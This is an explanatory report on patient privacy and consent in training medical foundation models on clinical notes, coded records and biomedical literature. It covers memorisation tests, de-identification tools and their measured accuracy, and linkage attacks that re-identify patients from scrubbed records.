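# Patient privacy and consent in training medical foundation models on clinical notes and biomedical literature

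## What medical models are trained on and how patients can be exposed

A medical foundation model is a large computer model that developers train on a broad body of medical data and then adapt to many tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay or estimating a patient's chance of returning within a month. The training data are clinicians' free-text notes, coded entries in electronic health records (EHRs, the digital files that hospitals keep on their patients), and published biomedical papers. Clinicians made the notes and codes to treat patients, who have rarely had a say in their use for training. This raises the questions of who sees the records while developers build the model and whether the finished model might reproduce parts of them.

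### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of unlabeled text. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. To reduce it, the program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model.

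Given the words "The patient went home on", a model trained on many discharge summaries will spread its probability for the next word over dozens of drugs, as well as words like "oxygen" and "Tuesday". Training on the sentence "The patient went home on warfarin" makes "warfarin" slightly more likely there next time. Training works the same way for a general fact about warfarin and a fact about one patient, which is why models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training records (memorisation). Some clinical models learn by a variant called masked language modelling, in which a program hides some of the words and the model predicts them from the text on both sides.

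Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many medical developers continue training a general model instead. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define this continued pretraining as further training of a general-purpose model on text from one domain. The training procedure is the same as in the original pretraining. Fine-tuning uses examples paired with answers, such as a discharge note and whether the patient returned within 30 days. Each of these stages changes the model's weights, and a developer can use patient records in any of them.

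### Notes, codes and papers

The best-known model built on clinical notes is NYUTron, from the New York hospital group NYU Langone. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained it on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients, about 4.1 billion words in all. They removed formatting but otherwise used the text "as is". The notes are working medical records, which the group cannot publish. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained NYUTron's successor, Lang1, on 180 million notes from 11.7 million patients, also as is, mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. Unlike NYUTron, which fills in blanks, Lang1 predicts the next token and can therefore write running text.

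To train the University of Florida's GatorTron models, Yang, Chen and colleagues gathered 290 million notes on about 2.5 million patients and used software to replace identifiers with dummy strings (*A large language model for electronic health records*, 2022). They then made the trained models public.

Coded records instead represent a patient's chart as a list of standard symbols for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, with extra tokens for the time between them. The model predicts the next event much as a language model predicts the next word. The largest example comes from Epic, an American supplier of health record software. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) was trained on a collection of de-identified records (with identifiers removed) that covers more than 300 million patients. Low-dose aspirin takes three tokens, and a blood test result becomes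 one of 30 ranges. The vocabulary has 14,704 tokens, and a procedure gets one only if it occurs at least 10,000 times in the data.

A coded record of this kind contains no names or free text and leaves out very rare procedures, but its full sequence can still be unique to one person. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) used coded hospital records with a median length of 337 tokens. For each patient in one of its tests, it used an opening stretch of the record that matched nobody else in the training set.

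EHRMamba2, a much smaller model trained on coded records, is useful for privacy research because its training data are open to researchers. Its forerunner, introduced in *EHRMamba* (2024), replaced the usual transformer design with one that handles long sequences better. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) chose EHRMamba2 for the tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* largely because they could check its output against the records it was trained on. Nobody outside Epic or NYU Langone can easily do that with Curiosity or Lang1.

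Meditron is an example of a model trained on biomedical literature. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of Llama-2, a general model from Meta, on 48.1 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from about 5 million full papers, supplemented by 16.1 million abstracts and some 46,000 clinical guidelines. About 1% was general text, included to keep the model from losing what it had learned before. The team removed author names, acknowledgements, tables and figures from the full papers but kept the main text, which is where a case report describes the patient. The survey of earlier work in *MedLLM* (2026) calls continued pretraining the dominant way to build medical language models and traces a line of literature-based ones back to BioBERT in 2020.

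The three kinds of data often end up in one model. GatorTron's corpus included 6 billion words from PubMed, the American index of biomedical literature, and Ren and colleagues describe a model called MedFound whose developers combined papers with real clinical data. The literature is much easier to get than hospital notes, but training on notes can improve a model's predictions about patients. The Lang1 team compared their model with a general model of similar size whose developers had continued its pretraining on biomedical text, and fine-tuned both to predict readmission. Lang1 did better at every amount of fine-tuning data they tried, and its lead was widest with only 100 examples. This is one team's result with its own model at its own hospital, but results like it keep up the demand for patient records.

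### MIMIC

Most published privacy tests of medical models use one source, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers use either MIMIC-III, which has free-text notes and covers 46,520 patients, or the newer MIMIC-IV. EHRMamba2 uses coded sequences from MIMIC-IV, as do Stibbe and colleagues, who trained on 228,508 of its patients.

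MIMIC makes testing possible because outsiders can hold both the model and its training data, but it also limits what a test can show. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes how MIMIC-III's curators used pattern-matching software and human checks to remove almost all identifying details, replacing patients' names with placeholders. To test whether a model would leak names, Lehman and colleagues had to put invented ones back in, drawn from US census data. Even then, only 27,906 patients had their name anywhere in their notes, and about one in ten of those patients' notes contained it. They point out that it is unclear whether notes elsewhere use names as sparingly, and a model has more chances to pick up a name that appears more often.

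### What in a note points to a patient

Here is an invented clinical note:

> Anna Brandt, record no. 4471902, age 34, drives the school bus in Little Ashby. Seen 12 March for hereditary angioedema, attacks now monthly. Has been drinking again since the divorce.

The name and the record number are direct identifiers, since either one is enough to find her. Her age, job and village, the date and the rare disease are quasi-identifiers, which can identify her in combination. There is probably only one 34-year-old school bus driver in Little Ashby, and anyone who lives there could name her. Her drinking is a sensitive fact, which does little to identify her but is what she would least want a stranger or an employer to learn. The rare disease is also sensitive.

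Under US law the whole note is protected health information (PHI), meaning health information tied to an identifiable person. The simplest US method of de-identification removes 18 categories of detail. It would remove the name, record number, village and date from this note but leave the age, job, disease and drinking.

Coded records also contain quasi-identifiers, including diagnosis codes, dates and birth weight (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025, *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*). The newest Curiosity model takes in birth weight as a range and, during the first week of life, a newborn's age to the day. Tonekaboni and colleagues classify infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health diagnoses as sensitive because they carry stigma.

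### Two routes of exposure

The wrong person may see Anna Brandt's note in the training text, or may get part of it, or a fact from it, by questioning the trained model.

Hospital staff and the engineers who prepare the data can often read notes with the names still in them. Hospitals also pass copies to outside researchers and companies, and what these recipients can do with the data depends on the terms. Hallaj and colleagues describe three common arrangements: anyone may download the data, a committee vets each applicant, or the recipient must do all the analysis inside a secure system and cannot take the data out. A hospital also exposes its notes when it sends them to an outside company's model for processing, regardless of what that model was trained on.

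Users can try to extract patient information from a model by typing prompts and reading its output. How much they can extract depends on what they already know about the patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests around this, giving the model no information, only age and sex, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a real patient's record. Someone who has the model's weights can also compute the exact probability it assigns to any sentence (such as "Anna Brandt has been drinking"), examine its internal representations, or train it further, all without the developer seeing.

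Rules that restrict access to clinical notes often don't cover the models trained on them. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers typically have to complete training courses before they can read MIMIC, but people usually publish the weights of models trained on it with no such requirement. NYU Langone trained on notes with identifiers left in and keeps its models in-house. The Lang1 team argues that a hospital with its own model doesn't have to send identifiable notes to outside companies. This reduces exposure to outsiders but doesn't address the risk from people inside the hospital. Florida removed identifiers from its notes and then released its models, so if the software missed a name, strangers may now have a model that learned from it.

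People often use privacy, confidentiality and consent interchangeably, but they mean different things. Privacy is a person's interest in controlling who learns what about them. Confidentiality is the duty of those the patient has told, usually a clinician or hospital, not to share the information beyond the purposes that justified telling them. Consent is permission the patient gives freely, knowing what it is for. A hospital that trains a model on its own servers without asking patients, and never discloses their information, has maintained confidentiality but does not have their consent.

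### Recall, precision and AUROC

Researchers score both medical models and attacks on them with measures such as recall and precision. In a trial between January and April 2022, the model NYUTron read discharge notes as doctors signed them and flagged patients likely to return to the hospital within 30 days. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a return, and NYUTron had flagged 2,692 of those. Its recall, the share of real cases it caught, was 82.3%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 20.6%, which means it raised about 13,000 flags in total.

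Both numbers depend on the cut-off chosen for a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead summarizes the trade-off between recall and false alarms across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. NYUTron scored 0.787.

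In a privacy test, the "case" may be a patient whose record was in the training data or a fact that the attacker hopes to recover. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nothing in a medical history predicts this label, so a model can predict it better than chance only if it has memorized it. To check that the test worked, they trained one model far too long on just 1,000 patients. Its AUROC was 1.000 for those patients and 0.500 for patients it had never seen.

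AUROC averages over all patients, so it hardly changes when a handful are badly exposed. Precision and recall are more useful in that case. In one test, Tonekaboni and colleagues gave EHRMamba2 the first ten codes of a patient's record, excluding any directly related to the condition, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the model's continuations contained a mental health diagnosis. Precision was 0.889 and recall was 0.004, meaning that nearly nine in ten flags were correct and that they identified four in every thousand patients who had such a diagnosis. Some of the correct flags may come from good inference based on the other codes rather than memorization, and neither metric can distinguish the two.

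## How identifiers are removed from clinical notes

De-identification takes two steps. A person, or more often a program, finds the details in a note that point to the patient, then deletes them, masks them with a label or puts realistic substitutes in their place. This is Anna Brandt's note with masks:

> NAME, record no. NUMBER, age 34, drives the school bus in PLACE. Seen DATE for hereditary angioedema, attacks now monthly. Has been drinking again since the divorce.

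And this is the same note with substitutes:

> Laura Keller, record no. 8820156, age 34, drives the school bus in Westbrook. Seen 21 April for hereditary angioedema, attacks now monthly. Has been drinking again since the divorce.

People can remove identifiers by hand, but the work is slow and they miss some. *A privacy-preserving distributed filtering framework for NLP artifacts* cites a test in which 14 clinicians looked for identifiers in 130 notes and found between 63% and 94% of them. It also reports that hand-labeling costs about $50 per 20,000 words. At that rate, labeling NYUTron's 4.1 billion words once would cost about $10 million, so developers who remove identifiers from a training corpus use software.

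### The 18 categories

De-identification software usually aims to remove the 18 categories of detail listed in the US Safe Harbor method. The alternative is for a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small. The federal regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) lists the Safe Harbor categories as names; places smaller than a state; dates other than the year, and ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and license numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

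The HIPAA Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The first three digits of a zip code can stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

The Safe Harbor list is harder to apply to clinical notes than it looks. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives examples in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2021). Clinicians' names may stay, and so may "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's home or the site of a car accident. But a hospital must remove a description of the patient as executive vice president of the state university, because it cannot rely on Safe Harbor if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. HHS also warns about ambiguous entries, such as "5/97", which could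 be a date or a ratio, and about acronyms that only a few employees understand. Even the best current tools have trouble with those acronyms.

### Rules and dictionaries

The oldest tools use no trained model. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes one that grew out of the MIMIC project and is still available from PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC. The program checks plain text against tables of names and places, and against search patterns for items with a fixed format, such as telephone numbers. It uses a few rules of thumb to settle doubtful cases, since a pattern for "one or two digits, a slash, two digits" will match 5/97 whether or not it is a date.

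Philter, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), uses a list of words that are safe to keep and a part-of-speech tagger, which predicts whether a word is a proper noun. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, tested it on 2,000 UCSF notes. Its recall was 99.5%, against 85.1% for the PhysioNet tool, but its precision was 78.3% against 90.6%, so it also removed more ordinary text.

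Much of that waste came from the tagger, which often mistook a capitalized word at the start of a sentence for a name. The dictionaries can't easily correct these mistakes, because 16,095 names in US census and Social Security data are also common English words or medical terms. The few patient-name fragments that Philter missed in the UCSF notes all belonged to one person with a six-part name. The hospital's own patient list would have been of limited help. After cleaning, it matched only 80% of the names in the notes, partly because notes also mention relatives and partly because clinicians misspell names.

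Rules for finding identifiers work best on the notes used to develop them. The PhysioNet tool finds 96.7% of identifiers in the PhysioNet nursing notes, which its developers used to build it, with the help of word lists drawn from those notes. Its recall was more than ten percentage points lower on notes at UCSF, and 69.8% on a public set of notes from another source.

### Neural taggers

A neural tagger labels each token in a note, for example as "patient name", "date" or "nothing". Developers train it on notes in which people have marked the identifiers, so it can learn from context that "Brandt" after "Mrs" is probably a name.

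Most of the public notes used to train de-identification systems come from contests run by i2b2, an American research program. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) describes the 2014 contest, which used the records of diabetic patients from two large hospitals, and a 2016 successor on psychiatric intake notes. The 2014 labels went beyond Safe Harbor and included professions. Professions and locations were the hardest for the systems to detect.

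The 2016 organizers also tested existing systems on psychiatric notes they had not been trained on. They scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The best system scored 0.80, the fifth-best 0.53 and the seventh-best 0.19. After the teams trained systems on psychiatric notes, the best score rose to 0.91.

Later and larger models also miss identifiers in notes unlike those they were trained on. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a tagger trained on i2b2 notes that found 39% of the names in the PhysioNet nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Intensive care nurses' shorthand looks little like a diabetes clinic's letters, and a tagger that relies on context does worse when the context changes.

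### Hybrids

Many hospitals combine patterns with taggers because patterns are good at finding record numbers and taggers are good at finding names in running text. Stanford's TiDE runs a general-purpose tagger and a set of patterns over each note and, when a list of the patient's real identifiers is available from the hospital's database, also looks for matches to that list. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes how Stanford then replaces whatever TiDE flags with invented text. TiDE is weakest on identifiers that have no fixed shape and aren't on any list, such as a pager code written after a nurse's name.

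Burkin tested the layers of a hybrid system separately and together on half of the nursing notes. A clinical tagger alone found 87.0% of identifiers, and a language model alone found 95.6%. Removing everything that either one flagged raised recall to 98.7%, but precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1%. Most of the additional identifiers the tagger found were place names. Burkin's toolkit also returns nothing if any of its detectors crashes, so that a note isn't mistaken for clean when the search has failed.

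### Prompted language models

A large language model can find identifiers without labeled notes from the hospital. The user gives it the note, instructions listing the kinds of identifier to find, and sometimes a few worked examples. Some teams have the model retype the whole note with the identifiers masked. Burkin instead had the model list the identifiers, then used ordinary code to locate them in the original note and discard any that the model had invented or reworded.

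Retyping the note is riskier because the model can change or drop other words. It may also reach its length limit before the end of a long note. Asking a model to check its own work can make the results worse. When Burkin had the same model review the identifiers it had found, it discarded about a quarter of the true ones, and precision rose by only three points.

The strongest models are mostly hosted services, so using one usually means sending identifiable notes outside the hospital. Burkin ran a 26-billion-parameter model on a single workstation to avoid this. The researchers at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston used hosted models under a contract that barred the provider from keeping the notes or training on them.

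### The Texas Children's study

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, compared these approaches on 100 notes from the hospital's childhood cancer service, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The team tested eight language models, two purpose-built systems (TiDE and the tagger OpenMed PII) and two simple baselines. To compare the systems on equal terms, the team ran TiDE without its list of known patient identifiers. The table shows results for some of the systems, and the language model results are for the basic prompt.

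| System | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | language model | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | language model | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | language model | 93.1% | about 88% |
| OpenMed PII | neural tagger | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| General tagger plus patterns | baseline | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| TiDE | hybrid | 75.9% | about 80% |
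| Patterns only | baseline | 57.4% | 96.4% |

Sonnet had the best balance between finding identifiers and avoiding wrong removals. DeepSeek found more identifiers but made 2,264 wrong removals, compared with Sonnet's 679. TiDE caught every medical record number, but only 48% of telephone numbers and 16% of identifiers in the catch-all category, which in the Texas notes included pager codes and internal extensions.

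The gap between the language models and TiDE probably depends as much on these notes as on the tools. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained little local shorthand, TiDE had the highest recall of any system at 97.6%. Giving it the list of known identifiers barely changed its recall (97.1%).

All of the systems struggled with the hospital's own vocabulary. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital itself, 15 building names and 8 department or clinic codes. Nothing in the 18 categories indicates that TCH is anything but a medical abbreviation. When the researchers named the main local categories in the prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61, but it also began removing clock times, drug doses and laboratory values, and its precision fell from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of what to keep recovered some of the lost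 precision. None of the 14 more complex setups, in which several models voted or one model audited another, did better than a single pass with good instructions.

The language models also removed 414 pieces of text that the human answer key did not mark as identifiers. Palacios and colleagues had an expert review 49 of these removals from the ten notes with the largest disagreements, and all 49 were real identifiers that the annotators had missed. Marking the same terms wherever they occurred added 227 identifiers to the key for those ten notes. Against the corrected key, Sonnet's recall with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%.

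That drop doesn't apply to the whole set, because the researchers chose the notes with the most disagreement. The corrections also came from the models' own output, which favors prompts that target the same terms. Still, recall measured against a human key is probably somewhat too high. A surviving "TCH" tells a stranger only where a patient was treated, but Palacios and colleagues argue that a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together be enough to identify the patient.

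### SHIELD

A second recent test, from Stanford, covers a much wider range of notes. For *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) chose 1,381 notes to cover as many combinations as possible of patient age, sex, race, ethnicity, note type and length. A language model marked likely identifiers, two people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements, leaving 10,229 identifiers. Because the reviewers started from the model's suggestions, the final labels may repeat some of its errors.

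Four language models received the same basic instruction. The best two averaged 90% recall across the nine categories of identifier, and one of the others found 97% of dates. No model found more than 66% of locations, and the weakest found 58%. The models caught most hospital names, but between a third and a half of what they flagged as hospitals, depending on the model, was something else.

Posada and colleagues then used one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label about 13,000 other notes, and used the labeled notes to train a small tagger that a hospital can run on its own workstation. The tagger reached 88% recall and 89% precision overall, but it inherited Gemini's weakness in detecting places and found 55% of them.

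Recall is measured slightly differently in SHIELD and at Texas Children's. Posada and colleagues count an identifier as found if the tool covers at least 80% of its characters. Palacios and colleagues count partial masking as a miss, while Burkin accepts any overlap. A two-point difference in recall between papers could come entirely from the scoring.

### What 96% recall leaves behind

The Texas notes had about 53 identifiers each. A tool with 96% recall misses 4% of them, or about two per note. A hospital that scrubbed a million such notes would leave about two million identifiers in them.

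Most of these would not be names. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the study, and names made up 22%, or about 12 per note. Sonnet caught about 93% of the names, so it missed a little under one per note, or roughly 850,000 in a million notes. Some of those belong to staff, so the number of patients' names is smaller. Names made up about 40% of the misses, a larger share than they had of all identifiers, because the model was better at finding dates.

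The missed identifiers were also concentrated in a subset of the notes. None of the eight models removed every marked identifier from more than 65% of the notes, so each model left at least one identifier in at least 35% of them.

How well the two million figure applies to other hospitals depends mostly on the kind of note. SHIELD has about seven identifiers per note, the PhysioNet nursing notes have fewer than one, and the MIMIC discharge summaries that Burkin used have almost 60. Long specialist notes and discharge summaries are the worst case, and they are also the most useful for training a model.

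### Substitutes and shifted dates

When software replaces names with a placeholder, any name it misses is easy to spot. In "NAME saw Dr NAME about Brandt's drinking", Brandt must be a real name. "Hiding in plain sight", which Stanford applies after running TiDE, instead replaces every name the software finds with an invented one, so a reader can't tell a missed name from the false ones. A model trained on the notes may still reproduce "Brandt", but whoever extracts the name has no obvious way to know that it belongs to a real patient.

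Replacing names with realistic substitutes gives weaker protection when a name occurs several times. Suppose the software changes four mentions of Brandt to Keller but misses the fifth. A reader could reasonably guess that Brandt, which appears only once, is the real name. Using a different false name for each mention would hide the real one better, but nobody could then follow who is who in the note. According to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, most de-identification software offers no realistic substitutes, and one tool that does, CliniDeID, keeps each substitute consistent across a record.

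Substitutes also have to be plausible. When Stanford described its system, the replacement names matched the patient's gender but not ethnicity, so a missed name that fits the patient's country of birth could stand out among substitutes that don't. Hiding in plain sight offers little protection against someone who already suspects that Anna Brandt is in the data and searches for her name.

Dates are treated differently because researchers and models often need the time between events. The usual method is to move all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. If Anna Brandt's visits on 12 and 26 March both move by 40 days, they become 21 April and 5 May, still two weeks apart. For SHIELD, Posada and colleagues moved each patient's dates by between 3 and 90 days. They computed the shift from the patient's identifier with a keyed function, so it is the same every time, but nobody can recompute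 it without the key. They also encrypted record numbers in a way that preserves their length and format, and changed ages above 89 to 89, leaving other ages unchanged.

Shifting hides the calendar date but keeps the pattern of intervals, which can itself be distinctive.

### What scrubbing costs

Every tool removes some text that it should have kept, including clinically important text. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, sampled 500 wrong removals from each of three tools on each of two sets of notes. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each removal changed the clinical content, for example by deleting a drug, a test result or part of the patient's history. The number that did, out of 500 per tool, ranged from 14 to 89 in referral letters from Alberta and from 252 to 444 in MIMIC discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of these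 changes as serious.

Llama 3.3, the language model in the test, had the highest share of harmful removals on the Alberta letters, with 89 among the 500 wrong removals sampled. But it made only about 2,400 wrong removals in total, against 18,500 and 29,600 for the other two tools. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 430 harmful removals for Llama and more than 800 for each of the others. On the MIMIC summaries, however, Llama made about 50,000 wrong removals, more than either of the other tools the physicians reviewed.

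There is no agreed way to measure this loss. Norgeot and colleagues point out that a word's value depends on what someone wants to learn from the note. An earlier automatic measure checks whether software assigns the same diagnosis codes to a note before and after scrubbing. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that it tracked the physicians' judgments poorly, partly because a patient's family situation or past procedures can matter for treatment without changing any code.

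Taggers can perform worse at a new hospital. Posada and colleagues cite one whose F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.86 between institutions. Their own tagger found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes but only 39% in the i2b2 notes. The drop was smaller for patients' names, from 88% to 79%.

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*. They trained a small tagger, BERT, on either the MIMIC summaries or the Alberta letters and tested it on the other set, and it kept a recall of 98%. However, the team had replaced the identifiers removed from both sets with names and addresses from the same software library, which makes the test easier than using the tagger on real notes from another hospital.

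**Unequal accuracy.** The same team then replaced the American identifiers in MIMIC notes with ones in the style of other countries and languages, keeping the notes in English. BERT's recall fell from 99% on US identifiers to 83% on French ones, 80% on Mandarin and Hindi, 77% on Spanish and 75% on Bengali. At those rates, a patient with a Bengali name and address would have about 25 times as many identifiers left in the text as a patient with American ones.

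Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, stayed between 95% and 97% throughout but removed too much text. Differences between men's and women's names were small for nearly all models.

Most of the gap seems to come from the training data, which makes it fixable. When the team trained BERT on identifiers from all the language groups, recall rose above 99% for each group. When they left out any one of five languages, recall for that language was still at least 98%. The identifiers were computer-generated, so the real gap may be larger or smaller, and few hospitals can measure it. Palacios and colleagues did not compare patient groups because the details needed to define the groups were among those they were trying to remove.

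Llama 3.3 processed 10 words a second on two graphics processors in the same study, while BERT processed about 2,000. A million discharge notes would take BERT about a week and Llama about four years on the same equipment. Hosted models are faster, but Sonnet cost about $0.009 per note in the Texas study, which would come to about $1.6 million for a corpus the size of Lang1's 180 million notes. The most robust tools are therefore the hardest to use on the corpora that foundation models need. This is the main argument for using a large model to train a small one, as Posada and colleagues did.

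Removing identifiers may also make notes less useful for training. *Synthetic4Health*, a project on artificial clinical letters, summarizes earlier research as finding a minimal but not negligible effect on later tasks. A small effect is plausible for tasks such as predicting readmission, since a patient's surname has little to do with the outcome. Losing doses, test results or dates is more likely to harm the model, which needs dates to learn how quickly a disease progresses.

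In 2020, Norgeot and colleagues proposed testing the effect of scrubbing directly by running the same tasks on raw and scrubbed notes and comparing the results. The NYUTron and Lang1 teams are well placed to do this at scale because they have the original notes and the computers to train on them. Comparing their models with GatorTron, which was trained on scrubbed notes, would not show the effect of scrubbing because the models differ in too many other ways.

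## What still identifies a patient after scrubbing

Even after software removes every identifier on the Safe Harbor list, Anna Brandt's note still describes a 34-year-old school bus driver with hereditary angioedema who has been drinking again since a divorce. In a linkage attack, someone takes such quasi-identifiers from a record, or infers them from the rest of the text, and looks for matching people on an outside list that has names. The attacker has a name if only one person matches, and even with 30 matches has a one-in-30 chance of guessing correctly and may be able to narrow the list in other ways.

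An employer who knows that Brandt was in the hospital in March can also start from her name and search the data for her record.

### From voter lists to news reports

The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney made linkage attacks famous in 1997 by finding the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. She matched medical data without names to a voter list with names, using the date of birth, sex and five-digit zip code that appeared in both. She later estimated from census figures that at most 87% of Americans have a unique combination of these three facts. Safe Harbor's limits on dates and zip codes block this particular match.

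Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, responded to critics who objected that there were few documented and verified cases of re-identification. Sweeney used a data set that anyone could buy from the state for $50. It listed all 648,384 hospital stays in Washington in 2011, with the patient's zip code and age in months, the hospital, the month of discharge, the length of stay and the diagnosis codes. Sweeney then collected local news stories from the same year that mentioned someone being hospitalized, mostly after car crashes and assaults. After dropping people taken to hospitals in other states, Sweeney had 81 patients to look for in the data.

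A news story typically gave the person's name, age, home town and accident. Online public records supplied the date of birth and zip code, and Sweeney translated the accident into likely diagnosis codes. A program searched the state's data for hospital stays that fit. It found exactly one for 35 of the 81 patients (43%), two or more for 21 and none for 25. A reporter reached eight of the 35 by phone, and all eight confirmed the match. Ten of the 35 records contained potentially sensitive information that the news had not mentioned, such as drug dependency or a venereal disease.

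Sweeney gave five difficult unmatched cases to a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine, who solved all five in two days using free web searches.

Washington did not have to follow Safe Harbor, and Sweeney matched patients using zip codes, discharge months and ages in months that were all more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. The result is therefore not evidence against Safe Harbor, but it does show that an acquaintance, employer or lender who knows a few facts about a hospital stay may be able to identify the patient's record. Clinical notes often contain more of those facts than the state's 88 columns did.

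### The New York University attack

A note has no columns to match on, so the attacker must first get the quasi-identifiers out of running text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested whether a small language model could do this. They took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, the hospital group behind NYUTron, and scrubbed them with Philter. They then trained BERT, starting from a version that had seen only general text, to predict six facts about each note:

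- the patient's sex
- the borough of New York where the patient lived, or "other"
- whether the patient's zip code had an income above or below the median
- whether the patient had public or private insurance
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note

The six facts were a rough stand-in for Sweeney's date of birth, sex and zip code. The team trained the models on 80% of the patients, used 10% to choose the best version of each, and tested the attack on the remaining 10%, about 17,000 people.

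The model beat chance on all six facts, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. It recovered sex more than 99.7% of the time, but Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove a patient's sex, and words like "she" or "prostate" reveal it. The month was the hardest to predict.

In predicting a patient's borough, the model had an AUROC, here on a scale to 100, of 58.6 with only the diagnosis, 78.4 with the scrubbed note and 82.8 with the original note, including identifiers. Scrubbing therefore removed only a small part of what the model could use. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

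Some of that signal may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed. Local abbreviations and clinic names survived scrubbing in the Texas Children's study, and a clinic name could easily reveal a borough. NYU Langone has three sites, so a model might also learn to recognize a note's site from its layout. The experiment does not separate these clues from the medical content.

To get from the six facts to a person, the attacker looks up everyone on a list of patients who fits the predictions, then picks one of them at random. The chance of success is:

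> P(correct person) = P(true patient is in the group) × 1 / (number of people in the group)

The numbers in this example are invented but close to the team's best result. The model predicts that a note is about a woman from Brooklyn who has public insurance and lives in a poorer area, and that it was written in one of a few months in 2016 or 2017. Thirty people on the list fit. If predictions this specific include the true patient for 10% of notes, an attacker who picks one of the thirty at random names the right person with probability 0.10 × 1/30, or about 0.33%.

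The attacker can accept more possible values for any of the six facts, for example three boroughs instead of one. The true patient is then in the group more often, but the group is larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every setting, and the best one identified 0.34% of patients. An attacker who guessed the most common value of each fact identified at most 0.0091%, so the model's rate was about 37 times as high.

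### How the rate depends on the list

Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans in urban areas and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. This projection isn't valid because the success rate depends on the length of the list the attacker searches.

The list in the experiment seems to have been about as long as the test set, since the baseline of 0.0091%, or about 1 in 11,000, is roughly what near-blind guessing would achieve among 17,000 people. On a list ten times as long, about ten times as many people would fit the same predictions, so the group of 30 in the example would grow to 300 and the rate would fall to 0.033%. On a list of 278 million people, the group would have about 490,000 members. The attacker would correctly name about 57 people in the whole country, the same number as among the original 17,000.

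That calculation assumes that the six facts are distributed across the country as they are among the hospital's patients. An attacker searching nationally could also try to infer the patient's city, which would make the groups smaller. More often, the attacker knows which hospital the notes came from and needs to search only that hospital's patients. To expose 800,000 people at the measured rate, someone would have to run about 14,000 separate attacks, each against a complete list of about 17,000 patients.

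The same calculation gives a higher risk for small hospitals and specialist clinics. With 1,700 patients on the list, the group of 30 shrinks to three and the rate rises to about 3.3%.

The risk also depends on who could have such a list. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has data on the complete patient population and acknowledge that this simplifies the problem. Voter lists give names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not insurance type or the month of a hospital visit. An insurer or a billing company has all of this information, as does anyone who steals their files.

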